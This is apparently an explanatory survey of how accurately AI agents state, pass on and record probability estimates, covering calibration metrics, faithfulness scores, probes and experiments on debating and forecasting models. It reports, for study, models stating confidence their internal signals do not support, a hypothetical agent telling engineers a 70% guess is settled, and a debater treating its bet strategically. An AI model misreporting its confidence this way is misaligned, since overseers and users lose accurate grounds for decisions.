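# How accurately AI agents state, pass on and record their own probability estimates

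## What it means for an agent to state a probability accurately

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, such as searching, running code, sending messages and keeping notes. It often has to express uncertainty in words or numbers, whether in a published forecast, a message to another agent or a note for the next day. People and other programs then act on these estimates. How well they do so depends on how closely the estimates match how often the events happen, how closely they match the model's own confidence, and how readers interpret them.

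Suppose a company's website goes down and an agent spends an afternoon looking for the cause. Based on the evidence, there is about a 70% chance that a change in the database settings caused the outage, and the main alternative is a faulty software update. The agent writes in its notes that the settings change "probably" caused the outage. The next morning, a new session of the same agent reads the notes, plans a repair around the settings change and tells the engineers that it has found the cause. It has no new evidence, but it has left out the 30% chance of being wrong, and nobody will now look at the software update.

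### What a later session has to go on

A language model is a function that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and returns an estimate of how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates how a system generates text from these probabilities, using the question of who directed *Fight Club*. The system draws one token at random, weighted by the probabilities, say "David", appends it to the question and runs the model again, which may yield "Fincher". Because each token is drawn at random, a model's output may state 75% confidence on one run and 90% on the next.

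An agent runs this function in a loop. Under the definition in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026), the model takes an action at each turn (asking the user a question, calling a search tool or thinking) and receives an observation. Both are logged in a memory that the agent can read in full. The agent can see other parts of its surroundings, such as a company's database, only by calling tools.

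The log has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one time. Many models also fill part of the window with private reasoning, which they write before the answer and do not address to its reader. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5, explains that developers cannot see this reasoning through the company's programming interface, though they can request a summary for some models. The system carries inputs and outputs over from one step of a conversation to the next but discards the reasoning, except during runs of tool calls, when the developer can pass it back. An agent may therefore carefully weigh 70 against 30 in its private reasoning and no longer have that reasoning at the next step.

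Less carries over between sessions than within one. Anthropic, an AI company, is quoted in VentureBeat as saying of long-running agents that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Its developer documentation describes two ways to carry information forward. Compaction replaces the contents of a long context window with a summary, and memory consists of notes that the agent writes to storage outside the window. Both pass on only text. In the outage case, the morning session has only the word "probably" from the previous day's estimate. It runs on the same model, so it could go back to the server logs and perhaps arrive at 70% again, but only if something in the note gave it a reason to.

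### Calibrated, faithful, understood

People who ask whether an agent's probabilities are accurate may be asking any of three questions, and a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others.

Stating a probability accurately partly means being calibrated. The stated probability, which is the number or phrase the agent gives, is calibrated if claims given 70% turn out true about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. An agent can report its internal confidence honestly and clearly and still be miscalibrated because that confidence is too high. Internal confidence is how likely the model treats a claim as being, estimated without asking the model. Suppose it is 90% for each diagnosis in a batch. The agent writes "90%" and the reader takes it to mean 90%, but 70% of the diagnoses are correct.

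Faithful expression is agreement between the stated probability and the internal confidence. It can fail even when the stated probabilities are calibrated. For example, an agent might learn to attach "70%" to every diagnosis because about 70% of diagnoses like these prove correct. But if the model is run a hundred times on each case, it might repeat the same diagnosis 95 times for half the cases and only 45 times for the other half. The stated numbers are calibrated and the reader understands them, but they don't match the model's internal confidence. Keeling and Street quote a similar remark by Stephanie Lin and colleagues, that a model "could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual". The loss is practical as well as moral. If the diagnoses repeated 95 times are right more often than those repeated 45 times, stating 70% for all of them keeps the reader from knowing which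 are more reliable.

The reader also has to recover what the writer meant. Suppose that an agent's internal confidence is 70%, that it always uses the word "possible" for this level, and that 70% of the claims it marks this way come true. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A typical reader would therefore infer a figure far below 70%. The outage case had the opposite error, because the morning session treated "probably", a fair word for 70%, as "certainly".

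Errors can also cancel. If an agent writes 90% when it should write 70%, a reader who subtracts 20 points from all its estimates can still make sound decisions. But if someone corrects the agent so that it writes 70%, and the reader keeps subtracting 20 points, the reader will act on 50%.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Ulmer and colleagues give the standard definition that a model is calibrated if, on average, 45% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.45 are correct, and likewise for every other confidence level. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of predictions, so learning the cause of a single outage cannot show that 70% was the wrong number to give.

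The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error. One sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability, takes the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share that came true, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Here are ten invented forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 |
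| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.18, so the stated probabilities were on average 18 points away from the frequencies. Ten forecasts are far too few to judge calibration reliably. The top row of the table, for example, has four forecasts, so the share that comes true can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and even an ideal forecaster would show a gap of at least 10 points.

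A forecaster that gives 50% to all ten claims has a calibration error of zero, because five of the ten came true. But its estimates are useless, because they don't help anyone tell a true claim from a false one. It lacks discrimination, which is how well stated probabilities separate true claims from false ones, whatever their absolute level. A common measure of discrimination, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The forecaster in the table scores 0.78, while the one that always gives 50% scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

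Real systems show this weakness too. Oh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 (both since superseded) carry out customer-service tasks in retail and telecoms, and tested whether the agents' stated confidence, aggregated over the turns of a task, predicted success. The AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.69, and the low end is barely better than chance. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, cite work by Taubenfeld and colleagues on models that try several lines of reasoning on one question, in which confidence measures with good overall calibration were often poor at identifying the correct line. An agent choosing between two explanations of an outage needs confidence estimates that distinguish the right explanation from the wrong one, and a low calibration error is no evidence that it has them.

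### The Brier score

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, correctly ranks the forecaster in the table ahead of the lazy one. It is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. The forecaster in the table gets 0.208 and the lazy one gets 0.25. The 0.208 is 0.25, the score for always stating the overall frequency of 50%, plus 0.033 for miscalibration and minus 0.075 for discrimination. The miscalibration term is the weighted average of the squared gaps, and the discrimination term reflects that claims in the three groups came true at different rates.

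The score also has a property that matters for honesty. Suppose a claim has a true chance p and the agent states q. With probability p the claim is true and the penalty is (1 − q)^2. With probability 1 − p it is false and the penalty is q^2. The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)^2 + (1 − p)q^2 = p − 2pq + q^2 = p(1 − p) + (p − q)^2

where the last step adds and subtracts p^2. The term p(1 − p) comes from the unpredictability of the event, and nothing the agent writes can change it. The term (p − q)^2 is the cost of stating the wrong number, and it vanishes only when q equals p.

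The agent does not know p, but the same algebra works with its own estimate in place of p. The agent therefore expects the best score from stating the probability it actually gives the claim. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, or strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score.

Some scoring rules that look sensible are not proper. If p is 0.7, as in the outage case, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, an honest 70% has an expected penalty of 0.42 and 100% has one of 0.30, so the agent scores better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, the expected penalties are 0.21 for 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%. By this measure, the morning session, which treated the cause as settled, did worse than if it had ignored the note and stated 50%.

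### Whether a model has probabilities of its own

An agent can state its own probability for a claim accurately only if it has one. Philosophers call such a probability a credence. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) explains credence as subjective probability or degree of belief, so someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks there is a one in four chance of rain. Whether language models have credences is disputed.

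The case that models have internal probability estimates to report starts with probes, small separate networks trained to read a model's internal activations. Probes can predict better than chance whether the statement a model is processing is true. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, go through the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet key conditions for having internal representations. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) extracts coherent probabilities from a model's internal vectors by requiring the extracted numbers to obey the rules of probability. It concludes that the model may lose information when it puts a probability into text. If so, the probability a model states can misreport its internal estimate.

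*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) lists four criteria for counting an internal pattern as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many internal structures to be approximately coherent, so coherence alone does not identify which of them are beliefs. A method that imposes the rules of probability and then finds numbers that obey them shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the model relies on it. Keeling and Street similarly argue that a probe may find a pattern that tracks truth but is not belief-like, and that even a belief-like pattern may not come in degrees. They think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive.

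The opposite view is that the outputs are only text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a speaker's intentions fix what words mean on a given occasion, such as whether "bat" refers to the animal or the sports equipment, and that language models cannot have such intentions. They borrow Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like an English sentence. On this view, a model that outputs "70%" has asserted no more than the ant has, which is nothing, and it has no opinion that the figure could misrepresent. They grant that readers often gain knowledge by pretending that the outputs have meaning.

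Checking whether a model's probabilities are coherent does not settle whether it has degrees of belief to report. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite systematically failed to add up to one. Human judgments deviate in a similar pattern, however, and this is not usually taken to mean that humans have no degrees of belief. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) put the same questions to one open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, and found that its probabilities broke the adding-up rule by 0.293 when taken from the first token of the answer and by 0.122 when the model wrote them out. If the model has a single credence, at least one of these readings distorts it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that attributing beliefs to models is often useful, but that these beliefs shift with the surrounding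 text far more than those of people or animals. An agent that opens a note in a fresh session faces about as large a change of surrounding text as it ever does.

Chalmers offers a way to speak of a model's probabilities without deciding whether the model has a mind. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a target, and we can say so without granting it a mind. We can likewise say that a model has probabilities, in a less demanding sense than human credence.

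Most of the practical questions can be answered without deciding whether models have beliefs. Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score require only a record of what the agent wrote and what happened afterwards. One can check whether a reader understood the meaning by asking the reader for a number or watching what it does next. Faithful expression can be tested too, if "internal confidence" simply names a measurement, such as how often the same answer comes back over a hundred runs. If a model writes "95%" beside an answer it gives in only 60 runs out of 100, the mismatch is real whether or not anyone calls it dishonest, and it gives a reader some reason to doubt the 95%. Someone who thinks the outputs are only text will deny that the model really believed 60%, and even someone who thinks models have beliefs should hesitate to assert it, because the two readings of Qwen came out so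 far apart.

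## Eliciting a probability and checking it against the model's internal confidence

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. This requires only the ordinary text interface, and the model generates the probability in the same way as the rest of its answer. Ulmer and colleagues reviewed 53 publications since 2022 on uncertainty that models put into words and found that most use only numbers. In their own tests of five commercial models, calibration errors reached 44%, and the models' hedging varied greatly with the subject and the conversation. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models' stated confidence stayed within a narrow range, which can mean poor discrimination between correct and incorrect answers.

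A model can also give its estimate as a phrase such as "likely", but someone has to convert the phrase into a number before comparing it with the model's internal confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses a conversion table based on studies of how people understand such phrases. The table's entry for "likely" covers 55% to 70%, so the conversion loses any differences within that range.

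A model asked for a probability before it answers can only estimate whether it will get the question right, while a model asked afterwards rates one particular answer. In the outage case, the earlier number would be the probability that whatever cause the agent ends up naming is correct, and the later number would be the probability that the settings change was the cause. The later number may also be inflated because the model now has its own argument for the settings change in its context.

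### Estimating confidence without asking

One way to estimate internal confidence is to run the model many times on the same question and count how often it gives the same answer. This needs only text output, but it takes many times the compute, and something (usually another language model) has to judge whether differently worded answers agree. The count measures how stable the answer is, and more stable answers tend to be more accurate. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), the share of sampled solutions that agreed on an answer correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

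The count also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the likelier tokens. Suppose an answer depends on a single token, and the model assigns one option a probability of 65% and the other 35%. At temperature 1, about 65% of samples agree on the first option. Temperature 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so agreement rises to 78%. At temperature 0, agreement is 100% because the model always picks the likelier option, although the model is the same in all three cases.

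Token probabilities avoid the repeated runs, because one pass gives the probability of every token in the answer. However, they are available only if the developer exposes them, and they measure confidence in a particular wording. "Fincher", "David Fincher" and "It was Fincher" are the same answer to the question about *Fight Club*, but the probability is split among them. A method called P(True) avoids the wording problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and reading the probability of the token "True".

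A probe requires even more access, because someone must be able to read the model's activations. Training the small network also requires a set of the model's answers marked right or wrong. The trained probe uses the activations to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. This estimate may differ from whatever confidence affects what the model writes, since the activations can contain information that the model doesn't use.

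### Thirteen answers out of twenty

Suppose the agent investigating the outage states a 95% probability that the settings change caused it. An engineer then gives the agent the same logs in twenty fresh runs. It names the settings change in thirteen runs and the software update in seven, so the sampled confidence is 13/20 = 65%, 30 percentage points below the stated figure.

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82% for the underlying rate. But chance doesn't explain the gap, because if the agent named the settings change 95% of the time, only about one in 30,000 batches of twenty runs would have thirteen or fewer that named it.

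The estimate of the model's internal confidence depends on how unclear answers are counted. If three of the seven other runs had written only that "a recent change" caused the outage, they would neither confirm nor contradict the settings change. Counting only clear agreement gives 0.65. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, subtract only the contradictions, which gives 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. Liu and colleagues count an undecided case as half a contradiction, which gives 0.725. The stated 95% is too high under all three rules, by 15 to 30 points.

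None of these calculations uses the real cause of the outage. If the logs contain a misleading timestamp, all twenty runs may wrongly identify the settings change as the cause. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if fifteen further samples all had the same meaning as the original. On a set of science questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and are now old, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

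Tan and colleagues then tested whether several confidence estimates could separate right answers from wrong ones. The table gives each estimate's lowest and highest AUROC across four models and two question sets. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Same error in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
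| Spread of meanings across samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, tested on the question set it was trained on | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, tested on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The sampling method does much worse in the right-hand column partly because that column contains only errors on which all the samples agreed. The drop in the other rows is more informative, because it shows that these errors are harder to distinguish from correct answers even using the activations.

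A second model helps, because models tend to make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on another model reading the same answer, the range for self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. This makes the estimate a better guide to the truth, but it no longer measures only the first model's confidence.

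### Scoring faithful expression

Yona and colleagues turned the comparison in the outage example into a score. A judging model splits a response into assertions and rates the decisiveness of each, which is how probable a reader would think it from the wording alone. The tested model then answers the same question 20 more times, and its sampled confidence in an assertion is the share of those answers that the judging model finds don't contradict it. The faithfulness of the response is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and sampled confidence.

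For example, suppose a note reads "The site went down at 14:10. The settings change almost certainly caused it." Every run agrees on the time, so the first assertion has a gap of zero. The second sounds like 95% but has a sampled confidence of 65%, a gap of 0.30. The score is 1 − (0 + 0.30)/2 = 0.85. If the agent had left out the time, it would have scored 0.70. An agent can raise its score by adding undisputed facts to a doubtful claim.

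The judge also introduces error. Liu and colleagues compared judges' ratings of hedged answers with how decisive people had found the same hedges. The correlation was 0.67 with their own scoring setup and 0.21 with that of Yona and colleagues.

Averaging the scores of single responses is a poor way to compare models, because a model that always sounds certain gets an average equal to its average confidence and so looks faithful on easy questions. Yona and colleagues therefore sort responses into ten bands by confidence and give each band equal weight in the average, which they call conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that always sounds certain gets a cMFG of 0.5, which they treat as the baseline.

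But a model could score much higher, 0.75, with the uninformative strategy of attaching "about even" to every answer. The bands spread confidence evenly from 0 to 1, so this hedge would be 0.25 away from the model's confidence on average. A rise from 0.5 towards 0.75 can therefore come from hedging everything, and one has to check whether decisiveness rises and falls with confidence.

### Prompting and fine-tuning for faithfulness

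Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and their scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked for hedges, the best score rose to 0.70, from Gemini Ultra. Even in the best cases, decisiveness was only weakly correlated with confidence. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and didn't hedge some that kept changing.

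Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets. Without a request to hedge, average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. To raise them, they wrote a system prompt that described the model as having high "metacognitive sensitivity", a precise awareness of its own uncertainty, and gave examples of hedges. On the factual questions in PopQA, GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.57 with a simple request for hedges and 0.75 with the new prompt. A prompt with the hedges but without the description reached 0.68 to 0.69, so most of the gain came from the hedging instructions. Human annotators preferred the new responses 83% of the time, which suggests that the prompts made answers more useful, but a model that hedged every answer would also score 0.75.

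Eikema and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own answers, with confidence phrases added. They sampled an answer from the model, estimated its confidence from how rarely other samples contradicted that answer, and added the matching phrase from the conversion table. If 13 of 20 runs agreed, the phrase in the outage note would be "likely". Sampling ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions took 15 hours, including the time to add the phrases. Training each model took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

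The three small open models scored 0.52 to 0.53 before training and 0.71 to 0.79 after it, when the hedges were written into the sentences. OLMo2 13B kept nearly all of its gain on two other question sets, scoring 0.76 and 0.77, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. The top scores are only just above the score for using "about even" in every answer. The sample answers are more encouraging, because the hedges differ from question to question. For example, the trained model's answers use "very likely" for Woody Allen having directed *Anything Else* and "unlikely" for Bryan Elsley having directed *Two of Us*.

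The second answer is faithful because the model named other people in most of its samples, though it is odd to name a director and add that he probably isn't the one. Unlike training that rewards calibration, this training uses no correct answers, so if all the samples repeat the same mistake, the model learns to call it "certain".

Methods for improving factual calibration may make a model's stated confidence less faithful to its internal confidence. When Liu and colleagues applied two such methods to GPT-4o-Mini, its faithfulness score on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one and 0.21 with the other. Across models, faithfulness was mostly weakly or moderately related to calibration error.

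### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and resampling the whole text would produce different steps in a different order, so the steps could not be matched across samples. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, therefore used prefix-conditioned sampling. They split the reasoning into steps at blank lines. For each step they sampled, they gave the model the original question and all the earlier steps, and had it continue ten times, for up to 200 tokens each. A small model judged whether each continuation was consistent with the original step, and they took the share judged consistent as the step's confidence. To limit computation, they used at most 20 steps from each text, always including the first and last. A check with up to 100 steps gave nearly the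 same averages.

The comparison included two other estimators, DeepConf and RCC (recurrent confidence chain). DeepConf rates the model as more confident when one of the five most likely candidates for each token is much more probable than the others. RCC starts from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, uses activations to select the tokens connected with the previous step, and blends the result with the confidence of earlier steps. The previous value makes up 60% of each new one, so if the previous value is 0.90 and the current step's own confidence is 0.30, the new value is 0.66.

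The seven models were all open: DeepSeek-R1, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it (trained on its reasoning), QwQ-32B, and two ordinary models with a reasoning-trained version of each. All are well behind the current frontier. The main comparison used five datasets: AIME (competition maths), SuperGPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam or HLE (expert questions), LegalBench (law) and MuSR (reasoning about stories). A judging model rated the decisiveness of each step. These are the averages with an ordinary prompt:

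| | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.499 | 0.585 |
| Decisiveness | 0.717 | 0.628 |
| Confidence: RCC | 0.730 | 0.813 |
| Confidence: DeepConf | 0.766 | 0.694 |
| Confidence: sampling | 0.682 | 0.760 |
| Faithfulness: RCC | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| Faithfulness: DeepConf | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Faithfulness: sampling | 0.660 | 0.674 |

The faithfulness scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones because Gani and colleagues average only over the range of confidence a model actually shows, so that a model isn't penalised for never being unsure. This makes it even easier to score well by always sounding equally decisive. If confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, a model that always sounds 80% sure scores 0.90. Scores around 0.7 are therefore weak evidence that wording follows confidence.

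To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with versions fine-tuned on long reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, Llama's typical output grew from about 800 to 7,300 tokens. Its decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, but its RCC confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89, and faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Qwen's faithfulness fell from 0.88 to 0.64. The fine-tuned models wrote more hesitations and corrections, but their measured confidence stayed high. Qwen's DeepConf confidence on SuperGPQA did fall, from 0.91 to 0.82, but its decisiveness fell much further, from 0.96 to 0.58.

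This shows that reasoning doesn't by itself make a model's wording more faithful. It is harder to say whether reasoning makes the wording less faithful, because some of the drop may come from the scoring. Gani and colleagues rated each reasoning step as a whole instead of first extracting its assertions, and one of the examples they gave the judge was a pair of questions rated 0.011 for assertiveness. A step in which a model writes "Is that right?" and then checks a sum may therefore get a very low rating even though it claims nothing. The comparison also covered only two datasets and one kind of training, and left out the sampling estimator.

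Other training had the opposite effect. Qwen3-8B, itself a reasoning model, scored 0.546 on HLE by DeepConf, while the DeepSeek model distilled onto the same base scored 0.785. Distillation made the wording more decisive and lowered the measured confidence, so the two matched more closely.

Prompts did little to improve faithfulness. The metacognitive prompt that had worked for ordinary models raised DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy on AIME from 0.63 to 0.77, but the average change in faithfulness across models and datasets was about zero under all three estimators.

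### Whether a model knows its confidence

QwQ-32B is more confident than DeepSeek-R1-8B according to RCC and sampling, but less confident according to DeepConf. The estimates also differ for a single text. In one LegalBench case, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence overruled an earlier legal holding, and its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.565. Its confidence was 0.676 by DeepConf, 0.726 by RCC and 0.880 by sampling. The faithfulness score for the same reasoning was 0.870, 0.747 or 0.615, depending on the estimator.

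Part of the disagreement comes from the scales. DeepConf takes the average negative logarithm of the top five token probabilities and divides it by 8, a number Gani and colleagues chose to fit the range they observed. If one token has a probability of 96% and the next four have 1% each, the score is only 0.46. With a divisor of 10, a score of 0.90 would become 0.72. Subtracting a DeepConf score from a decisiveness rating wrongly treats the score as a probability, like the rating.

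Rescaling cannot explain all the differences between the estimators, because they also rank steps differently. Across individual steps, the rank correlation with decisiveness was 0.445 for DeepConf, 0.210 for RCC and 0.163 for prefix-conditioned sampling. DeepConf is high when the next word is easy to predict, while sampling is high when the model would take the same step again from the same point. If an early step is wrong, all ten sampled continuations start from the mistake and may still agree perfectly.

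Sampling confidence can be far from confidence in the answer, as one MuSR story shows. Emily moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit, and the question is where Charles would look for it. QwQ-32B wrote three steps and wrongly chose the cockpit, with a sampling confidence of 1.000. DeepSeek-R1-8B went back and forth for 147 steps and correctly chose the cabin, with a sampling confidence of 0.535.

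Anyone who claims that a model "knows" its confidence therefore has to specify which quantity it knows. The disagreement among the three estimators weakens the inference from a match with one of them to self-knowledge in general. It doesn't prove that there is no quantity for the model to know, since all three could measure it poorly. Liu and colleagues chose sampling partly because other estimators had matched the models' wording poorly in preliminary tests, and Eikema and colleagues used sampled agreement both to write their training data and to score the result. Their gains are evidence that models can learn to report roughly how often they would repeat an answer. To support a broader claim, the wording would also have to match estimators that weren't used to train the model or choose the test.

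The narrower ability is still useful if the agent describes it accurately. Engineers who read "thirteen of twenty fresh runs blamed the settings change" know what was measured and can repeat it, but if the agent writes "65% confident", they have to guess whether the figure describes repeated answers, predictable wording or the chance that the settings change caused the outage.

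## Comparing private reasoning with the probability that is reported

A model's public answers often give little sign of how unsure it is. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge, and that hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Some questions omitted context, so the model had to guess what they referred to. Only 27 of the 471 answers to these questions mentioned the guess or the missing context.

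Private reasoning seems a more promising place to look. An agent might write in its reasoning that the software update went out at the same hour, then report only that the settings change caused the outage. Researchers have used three tests to check whether the reasoning is the better record. First, they compare the confidence expressed in the reasoning with the probability the model reports. Second, they add or remove evidence in the input and check whether the reasoning changes when the reported probability does. Third, they make the model answer without reasoning. If the probability stays the same, the reasoning didn't produce it.

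### Private explanations and bets in debates

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 240 three-round debates among ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All ten have since been superseded. After writing each speech, a debater placed a bet from 0 to 100, meant as its probability of winning, and explained the bet in a private field. In 60 debates, the opponents were different models. In the other 180, each model debated a copy of itself under one of three sets of conditions. Gemini 2.0 Flash then compared the confidence expressed in each explanation with the bet.

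| Opponents | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates in which both closing bets exceeded 75 | Explanation and bet more than 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% | 3.4% |
| Copies | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% | 9.9% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% | 10.8% |
| Copies that could see each other's bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% | 7.6% |

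Exactly one side wins each debate, so calibrated bets would average 50. Two calibrated forecasters with different information can occasionally both be above 75%, and each side here bet without seeing the opponent's latest speech. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go slightly too far when they call it logically impossible for both sides to be so confident. But this can't happen often if the bets are calibrated. In the debates between different models, 93 of the 120 closing bets were above 75, and at most 56 of those 93 (60%) could have won.

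The private explanations were overconfident too, though when an explanation and a bet disagreed, the bet was usually higher. Among copies, Gemini rated 10% to 12% of bets as too high for the explanation and 2% to 5% as too low, so the explanations were somewhat closer to the correct average of 50. But about nine in ten explanations were within 10 points of the bet, so most of the excess confidence was in both the explanations and the bets.

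Prasad and Nguyen suspect that models bet strategically when the opponent can see the bet. Among explanations that contained a number, 20.4% disagreed with the bet when bets were visible, compared with 17.6% when they were private. Each version had at most 360 bets, and only about half of the explanations contained a number, so chance could easily produce that difference. The average bets were also nearly the same in both versions.

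The betting rules are a more likely source of distortion. As Prasad and Nguyen described them to Gemini, the loser forfeits its bet and the winner receives both bets. If that means the winner gets its own bet back plus the opponent's, a higher bet only increases the possible loss, and the best bet is zero. If the winner is also paid an amount equal to its own bet, the best bet is 100 whenever the chance of winning is above 50%. A debater with a 60% chance should not bet 60 on either reading. One debater's private text was useful because it revealed that the bet was not a probability. The debater reasoned that its copy would bet high, and concluded that "I should bet the maximum amount to get the max dividend".

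### Stated confidence and probes in forecasting models

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) compares what forecasting models write with what their activations contain. The paper comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, and Eternis, which builds forecasting models. The experiments mainly used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that Eternis trained from Qwen3-8B. Goodfire's AI research agent ran them with human feedback, and the human researchers reviewed the designs and results.

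Each question has a short answer, such as the name of the court where a hearing will take place, and most prompts include news articles. The model reasons, gives an answer and states the probability that the answer is correct. It was right about 37% of the time, and the probability it stated averaged about 50%. Both figures stayed level over most of the temperatures tested, even though the model's answers to the same question varied more as the temperature rose. Its stated confidence therefore didn't follow the confidence one would estimate by resampling its answers.

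Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to predict whether its answer would be correct. They also trained probes on two unmodified general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
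| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The probe learned from answers marked right or wrong, while the stated probabilities received no such correction. The comparison therefore doesn't establish Sarfati and colleagues' conclusion that the forecaster's overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". When the forecaster stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Replacing the stated probabilities with these observed rates would recover much of the probe's advantage, since the probe and the stated probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones equally well.

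A separate experiment on competition maths supports this reading. Sarfati and colleagues took a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence and adjusted its stated probabilities to match observed frequencies. The adjusted probabilities had a calibration error of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe. The probe still discriminated better than any alternative they tried, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.87.

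The results for the two GLM models are better evidence of unreported information, because relabelling the stated probabilities in this way cannot raise the AUROC. However, in some runs the reasoning had already revealed the answer or a probability, which the probe could detect. Without those runs, GLM-4.5-Air's probe still had an advantage of 0.11, but the advantage of GLM-4.7-Flash's probe was no longer clearly different from zero.

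### Removing and adding evidence

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether the forecaster's reasoning reflects the evidence that moves its forecasts. They deleted one news article at a time from the prompts of 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. For each one, they averaged the stated probability over three runs with the article and over three without it. They also measured how much the reasoning text changed, beyond the variation between runs of the same prompt.

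In 460 comparisons, the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points when an article was missing. In 107 of these (23%), the private reasoning changed no more than it does between ordinary reruns, so someone who read only the reasoning would have learned less about the article's effect than someone who read only the probability. Across all comparisons, the correlation between the change in the probability and the change in the reasoning was only 0.22.

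The 23% is a rough figure, because averages of three runs also differ by chance. If the stated probability had a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, two such averages would differ by more than 5 points over half the time, even with the same articles in the prompt. Some of the 460 deletions may therefore have had no effect on the probability, leaving no effect for the reasoning to reflect. The text comparison is also crude, because it counts shared words and matching strings of characters and can miss one changed sentence in a long text.

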